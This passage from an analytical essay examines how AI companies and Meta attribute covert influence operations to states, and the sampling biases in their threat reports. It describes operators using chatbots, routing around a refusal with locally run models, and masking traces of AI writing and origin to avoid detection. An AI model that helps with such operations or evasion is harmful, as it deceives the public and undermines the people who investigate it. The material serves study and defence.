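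"Trolling Stone" doesn't fit in a country column. OpenAI thought that parts of it very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that others probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and filled the comment sections of *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition with complaints about its coverage of him. The Pakistani user worked for hire and had instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. A tally that gave a point to every country involved would give Uruguay the same count as Israel, even though OpenAI named no government and the subject gives little reason to suspect one.

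Entries also differ enormously in size. "No Bell" was a single ChatGPT account writing about African politics, and it counts for as much as the Chinese "cyber special operations" with their hundreds of staff. The totals also depend on where investigators draw the line between operations. In June 2026, OpenAI noticed that an X account from "Tech and Tariffs" had posted images of President Marcos that accounts from "Nine—emdash Line" had shared before, but decided that this was too little to establish a connection. With better evidence, OpenAI might count the two as one operation, which would lower China's total by one without any change in China's behaviour.

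In the cases listed in the table, OpenAI has repeatedly exposed operations from Russia, China and Iran, and occasionally from friendlier countries. It has not publicly tied any of these operations to a Western government.

### The other AI companies

The other companies' counts are much lower. Anthropic's first such report, in 2025, described one influence operation in detail. It was a commercial service that had clients in several countries and ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other users' posts. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled those of states but did not confirm a link to any. OpenAI later connected this service to the actor behind "A2Z", so the two companies' counts overlap.

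Google's January 2025 study of Gemini covered influence operators from Iran, China and Russia. Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of the use by such groups. This figure measures activity on Gemini, so it can't be added to a count of operations. Google's bulletins on YouTube cover more countries but mostly count closed channels.

Microsoft's threat analysts published a series on foreign interference before the 2024 American election, and it covered the same three states. Its subject partly determined which states it named, because a study of foreign interference in an American election would not include an operation run by the American government. The same is true of any report on threats to the United States.

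Three companies therefore add almost nothing to the list of states in OpenAI's table. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share leads, hire from the same small field and often start from the same earlier research. They may be right that these three states are the most active covert propagandists on their services, but they may also all be looking in the same places.

### The French and American militaries on Facebook

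Meta has published cases of the kind missing from OpenAI's table. In December 2020 it removed the network with links to people in the French military. The network originated in France and mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali. It had 84 Facebook accounts, six Pages, nine Groups and 14 Instagram accounts, and about 5,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Meta removed two Russian networks at the same time, one of which had been arguing with the French accounts online.

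In 2022 Meta removed 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two Groups and 26 Instagram accounts that originated in the United States. The network targeted Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Russia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and several other countries. Roughly 22,000 accounts followed the network's Pages and 12,000 followed its Instagram accounts. In its third-quarter report, published that November, Meta linked the network to people associated with the US military. By then, company staff had privately discussed fake accounts with the Pentagon.

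The public had learned about the American network three months before Meta named the military, when the analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their joint study, *Unheard Voice* (2022), in August. Twitter and Meta had given these outside researchers data on the accounts the companies had removed. Twitter's data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets, going back to 2012. Twitter listed the presumptive countries of origin as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta listed the United States.

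Graphika and Stanford found the same methods that threat reports usually describe in Russian or Iranian operations. The operators gave invented people computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets and tried to start hashtag campaigns. One account shared an article claiming that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Most posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the covert accounts had over 1,000 followers. The two most popular accounts in the data were open about their connection to the US military.

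The study used data from two platforms, so it gave a fuller view of the operation than a report from either company could have. Independent researchers had examined the accounts, so readers did not have to trust a company's description of its own government's operation. But the researchers did not identify the sponsor. Meta linked the operation to the military, and it had information about the people behind the accounts that outsiders lacked. The study required both a company willing to release its data and researchers able to analyze it.

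Meta's wider record also differs from OpenAI's. At the end of 2022, Meta said it had taken down more than 200 networks from 68 countries since 2017. The most came from Russia (34), Iran (29) and Mexico (13). Russia and Iran together accounted for less than a third of Meta's total, compared with almost half of OpenAI's entries. About two thirds of Meta's networks wholly or partly targeted people in their own country, whereas only a handful of those in OpenAI's table did.

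Domestic political operators have probably used ChatGPT, and some of the gap probably comes from what each company can recognise. Meta can recognise a party's fake accounts on Facebook because they act together, whoever writes the posts. To OpenAI, a campaign worker asking ChatGPT for short comments about a local candidate looks much like any other user. But OpenAI may also be less interested in domestic operations, or less willing to publish them. The table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, and they would have very different implications for neutrality.

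### From operations to named cases

A state's total depends on how many operations it runs and on what happens to them at each later stage:

expected named cases = operations × share using the service × share detected × share attributed × share published

The following numbers are invented. State A runs 100 operations. Half of them use the company's service, investigators detect 60% of those and attribute half of what they detect, and the company publishes 90% of what it attributes. The expected number of named cases is

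100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 13.5.

State B runs 20 operations. A fifth of them use the service, and the investigators detect half of those. The last two shares are the same as for A:

20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

State A runs five times as many operations as State B, but its expected number of named cases is 15 times as high. This is because State B's operators use the service less and are slightly harder to catch, and the effects of all three differences multiply together.

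B may well not appear at all, even if the company has no bias. If cases arrive independently and λ is the expected number, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ. For B, λ is 0.9, so that chance is about 41%. If λ were 3, the chance would be only 5%, and a zero would need explaining.

A count of zero is still some evidence that the company is hiding cases about B. If a reader initially thinks the company is equally likely to treat B fairly or to hide everything about it, seeing no cases should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of hiding from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.41), or 71%. With an expected count of 3, the estimate would rise to 95%. A 71% chance justifies asking the company questions, but it is far from proof.

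The absence of every Western government could be stronger evidence of bias than the absence of one. Ten states like B would have a combined expected count of 9, and a fair company would name none of them only about once in 8,000 tries. But if Western governments mostly avoid commercial chatbots for this work, each might have an expected count of 0.1, which would make the total 1 and the chance of naming none 37%. People who disagree about whether OpenAI's record is suspicious often disagree, without saying so, about the expected count for each state.

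The calculation also relies on cases being independent, but they often aren't, because a single tip can expose several networks at once. If the expected count were 3 but cases came in batches of three, the expected number of batches would be one, and the chance of seeing no cases would rise from 5% to 37%. Clustering therefore makes a state's absence less informative. A long list of cases from one state is also less informative, because several of them may come from the same lucky find.

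Two of the 200 networks in Meta's record were Western military networks, a rate of 1%. At that rate, OpenAI's 29 entries would have about a 75% chance of including none, so OpenAI's count of zero is consistent with Meta's record. This rough comparison assumes that Meta's 1% is accurate. If Meta missed or withheld Western operations too, the true rate would be higher.

### Why the shares differ between states

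OpenAI's own cases show how easily an operation can bypass a service. The Chinese user behind the "cyber special operations" reports asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described teams using their own machines to run DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can install. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with it.

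A Western military could run models on its own computers just as easily, and might be more careful about where it edited its reports. The share of its operators using the service would then fall almost to zero, without any decision by OpenAI. But Western operators are not always that careful. The people behind the American network on Facebook were careless enough for Meta to link them to the military.

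Detection depends partly on who is already investigating. Two of OpenAI's cases, "Uncle Spam" and "No Bell", began with leads from Meta. Meta had reported on the "Uncle Spam" actor in 2022, so OpenAI could compare the new activity with that report. In the "Helgoland Bite" case, investigators found that a Pravda network website was copying the operation's Telegram posts word for word. VIGINUM, the French agency, had already tied that website to a Moscow-linked network. In the "cyber special operations" case, OpenAI recognised a website it had linked to Spamouflage in 2024.

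Earlier work of this kind makes the findings about Russia and China more reliable and the next Russian or Chinese operation easier to find. An analyst who found a fragment of a Western government's operation would have much less to match it with.

The language of the prompts also helps investigators spot an operation. Someone who writes in Simplified Chinese, connects through a VPN and asks for comments in the voice of an angry American taxpayer stands out in a way that an American asking for the same comments in English does not. But covert operations by the US military have mainly addressed foreigners, and an American who ordered hundreds of Persian comments in the voice of a Tehran student should stand out too, if the company is looking for that pattern. An investigator who knows of no real Western operations could still test this by checking whether the detection software flags the Persian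 request about as often as the Chinese-language one.

Companies have the most discretion when they decide what to publish. The best study of what commercial reports leave out is about hacking. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared public threat reports from commercial security firms with those from independent research centres, using about 700 reports from 2009 to 2019. Only about 13% of the commercial reports discussed a targeted attack on civil society groups, such as activists, journalists and charities, and far fewer made one their main subject. The independent centres gave these attacks much more attention. The paper also traced how firms reported on three operations against civil society.

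The researchers attribute the gap to commercial incentives. Firms study the threats that worry paying customers, and they publish reports partly to advertise. A government agency or a bank can pay for protection, but a small human rights group usually can't. Anyone who treats the published reports as a representative sample of all hacking will therefore underestimate how often states attack their critics. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto that specialises in these victims, so he had a stake in the comparison. His stake is a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose and classified the reports, but the gap they found is large.

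The finding applies only partly to AI companies. It concerns the kind of victim more than the nationality of the attacker, and OpenAI does not depend on selling protection to the people named in its reports. OpenAI has also written at length about attacks on civil society. Its February 2026 report described the harassment of Chinese dissidents including Li Ying, Hui Bo and Jie Lijian, for whom operators made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. In "Sneer Review", operators generated 220 comments about a video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film.

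OpenAI covered these victims even though they could not have paid for a report. But the harassers in both cases were probably Chinese. A harder test would be a case in which a friendly government or its contractor harassed an activist, and the table has no clear example. The hacking study's warning about samples still applies. A published series reflects the publisher's reasons for publishing as well as the threats themselves, and adding more reports from similar companies won't correct that.

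### An AI-assisted operation aimed at Iran

The closest thing to a missing case is an operation that the Citizen Lab described in October 2025 and called "PRISONBREAK", in which more than 50 fake profiles on X urged Iranians to revolt against their government. The operators created the network in 2023 but did almost all their posting from January 2025, and some of it coincided with Israel's bombing of Iran that June.

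The network's name comes from its most striking effort. On 23 June, while Israel was attacking Evin Prison in Tehran, the network posted a video of an explosion at the gate, which the researchers concluded was AI-generated. Other posts called on people to go to the prison and free the inmates, which could have put anyone who did so in serious danger. News outlets presented the video as real. That coverage alone would meet the description of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, although most of the network's posts attracted little genuine attention.

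The Citizen Lab considered several explanations and judged that the evidence best fit an operation run by an unidentified Israeli government agency, or by a contractor under its close supervision. This assessment falls short of proof. The researchers relied heavily on timing and on the operators' apparent advance knowledge of the strikes, and they had no prompts, payment records or internal documents. An AI company whose tools the operators had used might have had some of these.

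None of OpenAI's reports up to October 2026 describes the operation, and no other AI company appears to have published a matching case. The companies may have kept quiet about an American ally, but OpenAI could also have applied the same rules to everyone and had nothing to report. The researchers could not tell from the posts whose account had produced the video, and the operators may have used a model on their own computers or a service that publishes no threat reports.

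"PRISONBREAK" establishes that the first number in the formula is probably above zero for at least one government friendly to the United States, even in recent years and for operations that use AI. It also shows why the count needs a second source. A reader who followed only OpenAI's series would know about seven invented journalists who defended Iran during its conflict with the United States, but not that someone had used fake Iranian personas to target Iran the year before.

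Tools built from these reports can reproduce the same imbalance. The benchmark InfoOpsBench (2026) draws only on Russian, Chinese and Iranian material, a practical starting point because those states have the largest public archives. But a developer could not tell from a good score how a system handles an operation like "PRISONBREAK" or the American network of 2022. If companies tuned their detection to material of this kind, they would get better at finding operations by the states they already name, and future counts would be even more uneven than those in this table.

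## How the evidence for attribution is presented

A country appears in those counts because a company decided that an operation came from it. Readers can check much more of the evidence for that decision in some cases than in others.

### From a country to a sponsor

Attribution has four steps, and each needs different evidence. Investigators usually start with the country of origin, and language, working hours and connection data may be enough to establish it. To identify the operator, they need something that belongs to a particular person or group, such as a payment card, a device or a private email address that also appears in the operation. They then identify the institution the operator works for, and the best evidence of that is internal paperwork. To name a sponsor, they need proof that somebody else ordered or paid for the work, such as a contract or a message from a client.

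A company can correctly name a network's country of origin and still mislead readers about who was responsible. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that originated in France and Spain and targeted France and seven African countries. Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals and helping to hide where the network really came from. Another network, from Ukraine and Bulgaria, called for support for Ukraine's military. Meta traced it to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria and did not claim that Ukraine's government was involved.

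Evidence about sponsors often comes from leaks. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes correspondence between Sofia Zakharova, an official in Vladimir Putin's office, and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company known for its part in "Doppelganger", the operation that imitates Western news sites. Such messages can show who gave the orders, which an AI company usually can't learn from prompts typed by the contractor's junior staff, even if it has many of them.

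### The usual indicators

OpenAI usually mentions the language of the prompts. This is good evidence of what language a user speaks but weaker evidence of where they live, since millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel also speak Russian. The script can help narrow down the location. In one case from February 2026, OpenAI banned users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. Operators could fake their language by running every prompt through a translator, but they would have to do so for months without a mistake, so a long record of prompts is more convincing than a handful.

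The language of a user's prompts can also be better evidence about their employer than about them. The person behind "No Bell" wrote mainly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions, which they said came from their manager. A freelancer in almost any country could have been sent such instructions and pasted them in.

Using a VPN is weak evidence by itself. An operator in Russia needs one to reach ChatGPT, but other people also use VPNs to hide their location. VPN use is also the easiest indicator to fake, because anyone can turn one on. It mainly helps explain why an account that seems to connect from Germany may not be German.

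Operators' working hours narrow down the time zone but don't identify the country. Beijing keeps the same time as Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and in summer Moscow keeps the same time as Tel Aviv and Kyiv. Days off on national holidays distinguish countries better. Operators can change their shifts to mislead investigators, and a script connected to a model can run at any hour.

Several weak indicators can add up to a strong case, but only if they aren't different signs of the same thing. The following numbers are invented. Suppose investigators start with a 20% chance that an operator is in Russia. Operators in Russia write their prompts in Russian 90% of the time, and operators elsewhere 10% of the time. Finding Russian prompts therefore raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%.

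The investigators then notice that the operator keeps Moscow office hours, as 80% of operators in Russia do but only 20% of operators elsewhere. But the remaining suspects outside Russia are mostly Russian speakers in places like Ukraine and Israel, and perhaps 60% of them keep the same hours. The odds that the operator is in Russia should therefore rise only to 3:1, or 75%. An investigator who treated the two clues as independent would use the 20% figure and be much too confident, putting the odds at 9:1, or 90%.

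Official jargon is stronger evidence of the institution involved, because someone who uses an organisation's private vocabulary probably works in it or near it. The evidence weakens once the vocabulary becomes public, because a forger can then learn it. For example, the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translated an SDA planning file and published it with a link to the Russian original.

What users say about themselves is most convincing when they have no reason to lie. Some of the Cambodian scammers in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Boasts in a sales pitch are less convincing. One user in the "Fish Food" case had ChatGPT translate and edit plans on behalf of Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following. The plans included campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI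 found no matching activity on the ground there. The plans are good evidence of what someone wanted to sell, but they don't show that anyone bought it.

An uploaded work report can lead investigators to the institution behind an operation, because the author was writing for a boss and had no reason to hide where they worked. The report may still be inaccurate, since people exaggerate to their bosses. An operator who knows that AI companies read suspicious chats could also upload forged reports to incriminate another country. The forgery would be hard to keep up if the reports had to predict events that outsiders could later check.

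How well an overlap with a known network supports an attribution depends on what the two operations share. OpenAI found text from one of the "Fish Food" users on Rybar's own Telegram channel, where an outsider could not simply have posted it. A shared contractor is weaker evidence because contractors can have many clients. Meta found, for example, that Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, had given work to the same contractor. Shared public images and hashtags are weaker still, since anyone can copy them to look like an older operation. Any mistake in the earlier attribution also carries over to a new one based on the overlap.

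### "Likely", "very likely" and "linked to"

American intelligence agencies have a standard for expressing uncertainty, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which matches words to ranges of probability:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
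| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The standard doesn't bind companies, and OpenAI did not define "likely" or "very likely" in either its February or August 2026 report. It does seem to treat "very likely" as the stronger term. In "Trolling Stone", it used "very likely" for three of the countries involved and "likely" for two others. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI's "likely" means 55% or 80%.

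The wording can also change within a report. In August, OpenAI first described the Burke Institute accounts as "originating in Russia", wrote a few paragraphs later that they "very likely originated in Russia", and later referred simply to "ChatGPT users in Russia". Under the intelligence standard, "very likely" would leave a 5% to 20% chance that the accounts came from somewhere else. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of cases. If each of the nine Russian entries in OpenAI's record independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all nine were right would be 39%.

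Uncertainty also accumulates from one step of attribution to the next. Suppose investigators think there is a 90% chance that an operation came from a certain country, a 70% chance that they have the right firm if it did, and a 70% chance that the government hired the firm if they do. The chance that the whole account is correct is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44.

A report could truthfully use "very likely" once and "likely" twice, and the full story would still be more likely wrong than right.

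"Linked to" is less informative than any of these terms, because it gives neither a probability nor a relationship. OpenAI described the "cyber special operations" account as "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which could mean a serving officer, a contractor or an informant. Meta uses "links to actors in Russia" for the Burke network and reserves "attributed" for cases where it says more about the people or organisation responsible. The two terms seem to form a scale, but Meta doesn't explain how it chooses between them.

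### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's published evidence for a Russian origin came mostly from the users' behaviour. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. OpenAI also cited an article about German politics on the institute's website that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

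All of this fits operators in Russia, but most of it would also fit Russian speakers living in Israel. The operators' use of VPNs is slight evidence for Russia, since people in Israel can use ChatGPT without one. OpenAI may have had better evidence that it did not publish. The evidence it did publish is stronger for the operators speaking Russian than for their being in Russia.

Meta's findings strengthened the case for Russia. OpenAI published its report on 25 August and, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta published two days later. Meta had removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Its investigation "revealed links to actors in Russia", but it named no company or sponsor. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertising, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta started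 from information that OpenAI had shared, so it did not discover the network independently. But it could examine accounts and payments that OpenAI couldn't see, so its agreement is stronger evidence than a repetition of OpenAI's view would be.

Journalists and researchers confirmed much of the deception. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that the website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Fortune that she had no association with the institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Two of the other listed experts had died before the institute existed. These checks show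 that the institute misled people about who worked with it, but they provide no evidence of who ran it.

According to IsraelInfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России*, the French newspaper Le Monde found that the institute's website asked for donations to an Israeli bank account. Dor Moriah, a registered Israeli organisation that supports Russian-speaking immigrants, used the same account. Several people who publicly promoted the institute's work came from Russia, lived in Israel and had taken part in Dor Moriah events.

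A shared bank account is stronger evidence than a shared language, because somebody has to control it. The account connects the institute to an organisation in Israel, but not to the ChatGPT users in Russia. No published evidence settles whether the people in Israel directed the operation, worked for it, or believed that they were helping a real think tank.

Leaked documents point to a possible institution on the Russian side. Three months before OpenAI's report, Blau described an SDA proposal for a research institute in Israel that would give Russian messages a respectable source. The plan included an office in Haifa and salaries for three Israeli founders, with a budget of about 8.8 million rubles ($125,000) for the first six months. The documents did not show that the SDA had carried out the plan.

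Šlerka (2026, *International Burke Institute*) obtained the full proposal, whose metadata gave a creation date of 28 December 2024. The Burke Institute's domain was registered exactly eight weeks later. The SDA's later planning file lists a think tank whose English website had already launched, with a target of 50 items a month reworked from the output of respected think tanks. This description closely resembles the Burke Institute, which filled its site with other people's research.

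The resemblance is suggestive, and the institute can't have copied the plan from the press, because it was running months before journalists published the leak. But the planning file doesn't name the institute, the file's claims of progress are unverified, and the institute gave an address in Tel Aviv instead of Haifa. Šlerka found no technical overlap between the two and wrote that there was no evidence that the SDA ran the institute. The plan is a good lead, but it doesn't establish who was behind the site.

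In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, the institute said that it "strongly rejects" Le Monde's claims and had deliberately chosen Israel as a setting for independent thought. It also argued that others' use of its publications was not evidence of cooperation or funding. This last point has some merit, since people can promote an institute they don't control, but it doesn't explain the copied articles or the borrowed names. Brandt noted that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial, and that the institute listed no founder or leader.

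Some of the uncertainty disappeared in press reports. Where OpenAI wrote "may also have represented" about the people in Israel, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote "represented". IsraelInfo wrote that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky had denied any involvement, but six weeks later Šlerka found that neither had officially commented.

### China's "cyber special operations"

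The February 2026 case looks stronger at first, because OpenAI had what appeared to be an operator's own status reports. But these reports were also its main source for much of what it described, so the case depends on how many of the user's claims OpenAI could match to something public:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A campaign against Sanae Takaichi used a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" | The hashtag, with memes on the same themes, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
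| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with that exact phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 |
| Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 news report of such rumours, and an X account that posted an obituary that August |
| Operators created copies of Hui Bo's X account and filed false complaints to get the real one restricted | The copies and the restriction, but no proof of what caused it |
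| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in Hui Bo's name, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| A smear campaign tied Wang Dan and two other dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts naming the three together on several platforms, apparently since mid-2023 |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing reported |
| Operators forged documents from a US county court | Nothing reported |
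| One province had 300 people doing this work | Nothing reported |

The Takaichi campaign is the strongest of the matches because of its timing. The user asked for ChatGPT's help in mid-October 2025, before the hashtag began to spread, and the later status report followed most of the draft plan's structure. Someone who had only read about the campaign and wanted to take credit for it could not have asked for help with it beforehand.

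By contrast, Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the false rumours of Jie's death in October 2023, so anyone could have read about them since then. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not attribute the X account with the obituary to a specific operation. The website has a similar weakness as evidence because its logo was public, although the user did know what its creators called it.

One X account was used in both campaigns. In January 2025, it posted nine replies to the dissident Li Ying that insulted him and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it posted five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi. This makes it more plausible that the same people ran both campaigns, as the user's reports implied, though operators can buy old accounts from each other.

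The claims about size are the hardest to check. "At least hundreds of staff" comes from the user's reports, and so does the claim about Chinese AI models, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. The user may have inflated both, but also reported failures that someone trying to impress a superior would probably have left out. By the user's account, platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3%.

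OpenAI did not say how it knew that the user was associated with Chinese law enforcement. Other evidence makes the association plausible. The website belonged to Spamouflage, which Meta attributed in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. American prosecutors charged Chinese police officers that year with running a similar campaign against dissidents abroad. The public traces support OpenAI's account of the methods quite well, but readers have to rely on OpenAI for the user's identity and on the user for the number of staff.

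### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on hacking rather than propaganda. It stated with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company did not show its evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state.

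Security researchers objected that they could check almost none of this. Cybersecurity reports usually include "indicators of compromise", such as malicious domains, network addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, which other organisations can use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic's report included none. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and the security blogger djnn argued that the report fell below the industry's normal standard and that a company shouldn't accuse a state without showing how it reached its conclusion.

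Anthropic had a partial excuse, since it wrote that the hackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, whose traces would not identify one group. But the hackers' servers and domains might have identified one, and the use of common tools doesn't explain why Anthropic did not explain its attribution. The day after publication, the company corrected its statement that the attackers made thousands of requests per second to say that they made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also said that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may therefore have seen more evidence than the public did. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

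The attribution may be correct, since Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions, which its critics couldn't. But "high confidence" describes a company's view of its own evidence, so it can't replace that evidence for readers who have seen none of it.

### What accused governments say

Governments usually answer these reports with a general denial, if they answer at all. When OpenAI and Microsoft reported on state-linked hackers in February 2024, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China". After Anthropic's report, the embassy said China was not involved, according to the BBC. In August 2024, when Microsoft and Donald Trump's campaign accused Iranian hackers of interfering in the American election, Iran's mission to the United Nations said its government had no intention of interfering. The Kremlin has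 long denied interfering in other countries' elections. Putin's office, Zakharova and the SDA did not reply to questions about the leaked documents, according to Blau.

Readers learn very little from a blanket denial, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. A specific rebuttal would be more informative. China could, for example, challenge the dates or wording of a status report, but not if it has never seen the report. Companies that publish little therefore make it easy for governments to answer with slogans. A government can also truthfully deny ordering an operation that came from a contractor in its capital looking for clients, so it matters how a company labels the people it catches.

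### Reasons to withhold evidence

Companies have good reasons to leave names and raw conversations out of their reports. A chat log may contain personal details about the operator and the operator's targets. The user in the February case described the interrogation of a young woman in China over a tweet, and publishing those prompts in full might have exposed her a second time. A company may also have accused the wrong person. These reasons don't apply to a chart of working hours or to a statement that investigators relied on payment records.

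The other reason is that operators read the reports. Users in "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" tried to remove em-dashes from their text because people had come to see them as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI showed that the Burke Institute's site had attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the site had replaced her name with that of Kate Hooper, one of the article's real authors. If a report revealed that a careless login gave away an operator's location, the operator would avoid making that mistake again.

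This argument is much stronger for evidence that investigators still depend on than for evidence that is already public. OpenAI has already said publicly that it looks at language, script, VPNs and office hours, so it would lose little by saying which of these it relied on most in a given case. Domains and account names lose most of their value to operators once a company has exposed them. Meta publishes such indicators for its influence cases on GitHub, including those for the Burke network, so that other researchers can look for the same operations elsewhere.

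Even full publication would leave some doubt, because a screenshot of a prompt is easy to fake and readers cannot confirm that a conversation took place on a company's servers. Outsiders with access to the original records could check that, which is one reason some proposed standards rely on independent review. For everyone else, the most useful evidence exists outside the company, like the hashtag against Takaichi or the Israeli bank account.

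## States, contractors and companies: who gets the label

Governments often hire firms to run influence operations. A publisher that catches one of these firms can name the firm, the country it works from or the government that pays it, and the choice affects whom readers blame. If publishers always name only the firm, a government can keep its name out of threat reports by hiring a contractor. But if they always name the government, they will sometimes blame it for work the firm did for another client, or did on its own initiative in the hope of winning a contract. To be consistent, publishers should name whichever of the three the evidence supports, and use equally strong words when the evidence is equally strong.

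### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

OpenAI and Meta both exposed the Israeli firm STOIC in late May 2024. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) headed the case "For-hire Israeli threat actor" and stated as fact that STOIC, a political campaign management firm, operated the network. Meta's first-quarter *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) listed the same operation under "Israel" and reported "links to STOIC". Neither report mentioned a client.

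In its report, OpenAI labelled three of the other operations "persistent" Russian, Chinese or Iranian threat actors. In its announcement, it listed "a Chinese network" and "an Iranian operation", but described the Israeli case as "activity by a commercial company in Israel", explaining that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company".

The closest comparison is with "Doppelganger", which also involved a contractor, the Social Design Agency. OpenAI's case study called the actor Russian and mentioned no company. The US Treasury had already tied "Doppelganger" to the Kremlin, and Franklin and colleagues repeated the phrase "at the direction of the Russian Presidential administration". Nobody had yet published anything similar about STOIC's client, so the different labels don't necessarily show harsher treatment of Russia.

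The press changed the labels again. OpenAI had referred to "operators in" Russia, China and Iran. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* referred in its first sentence to actors linked to the governments of those three countries and did not mention Israel there. Michigan Public's headline included Israel but not Iran, while its photo caption included Iran but not Israel.

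Six days after OpenAI's announcement, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. Four current and former members of the ministry confirmed the connection, and the reporters had seen documents that included a message giving the budget, according to the version carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024). The Israeli newspaper Haaretz also reported that the ministry had commissioned the campaign, but said a private organisation ran it because the ministry feared exposure, according to The New Arab's *Israel reportedly organised online disinformation campaign to gain US support*.

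FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, published technical evidence the same day. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024) explains that five websites shared an internet address. Their source code referred to "stoico", the name of STOIC's domain, and to a user whose name resembled that of a co-founder of the firm. This is good evidence that STOIC built the sites, but it does not show who paid for them.

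The case against the ministry therefore depends on officials whom the Times did not name and on documents that readers can't see. The ministry denied any involvement and any connection to STOIC, and the minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slander. STOIC did not respond to either news organisation. Still, the ministry probably did pay, because two newspapers named it and one of them had both officials and documents as sources.

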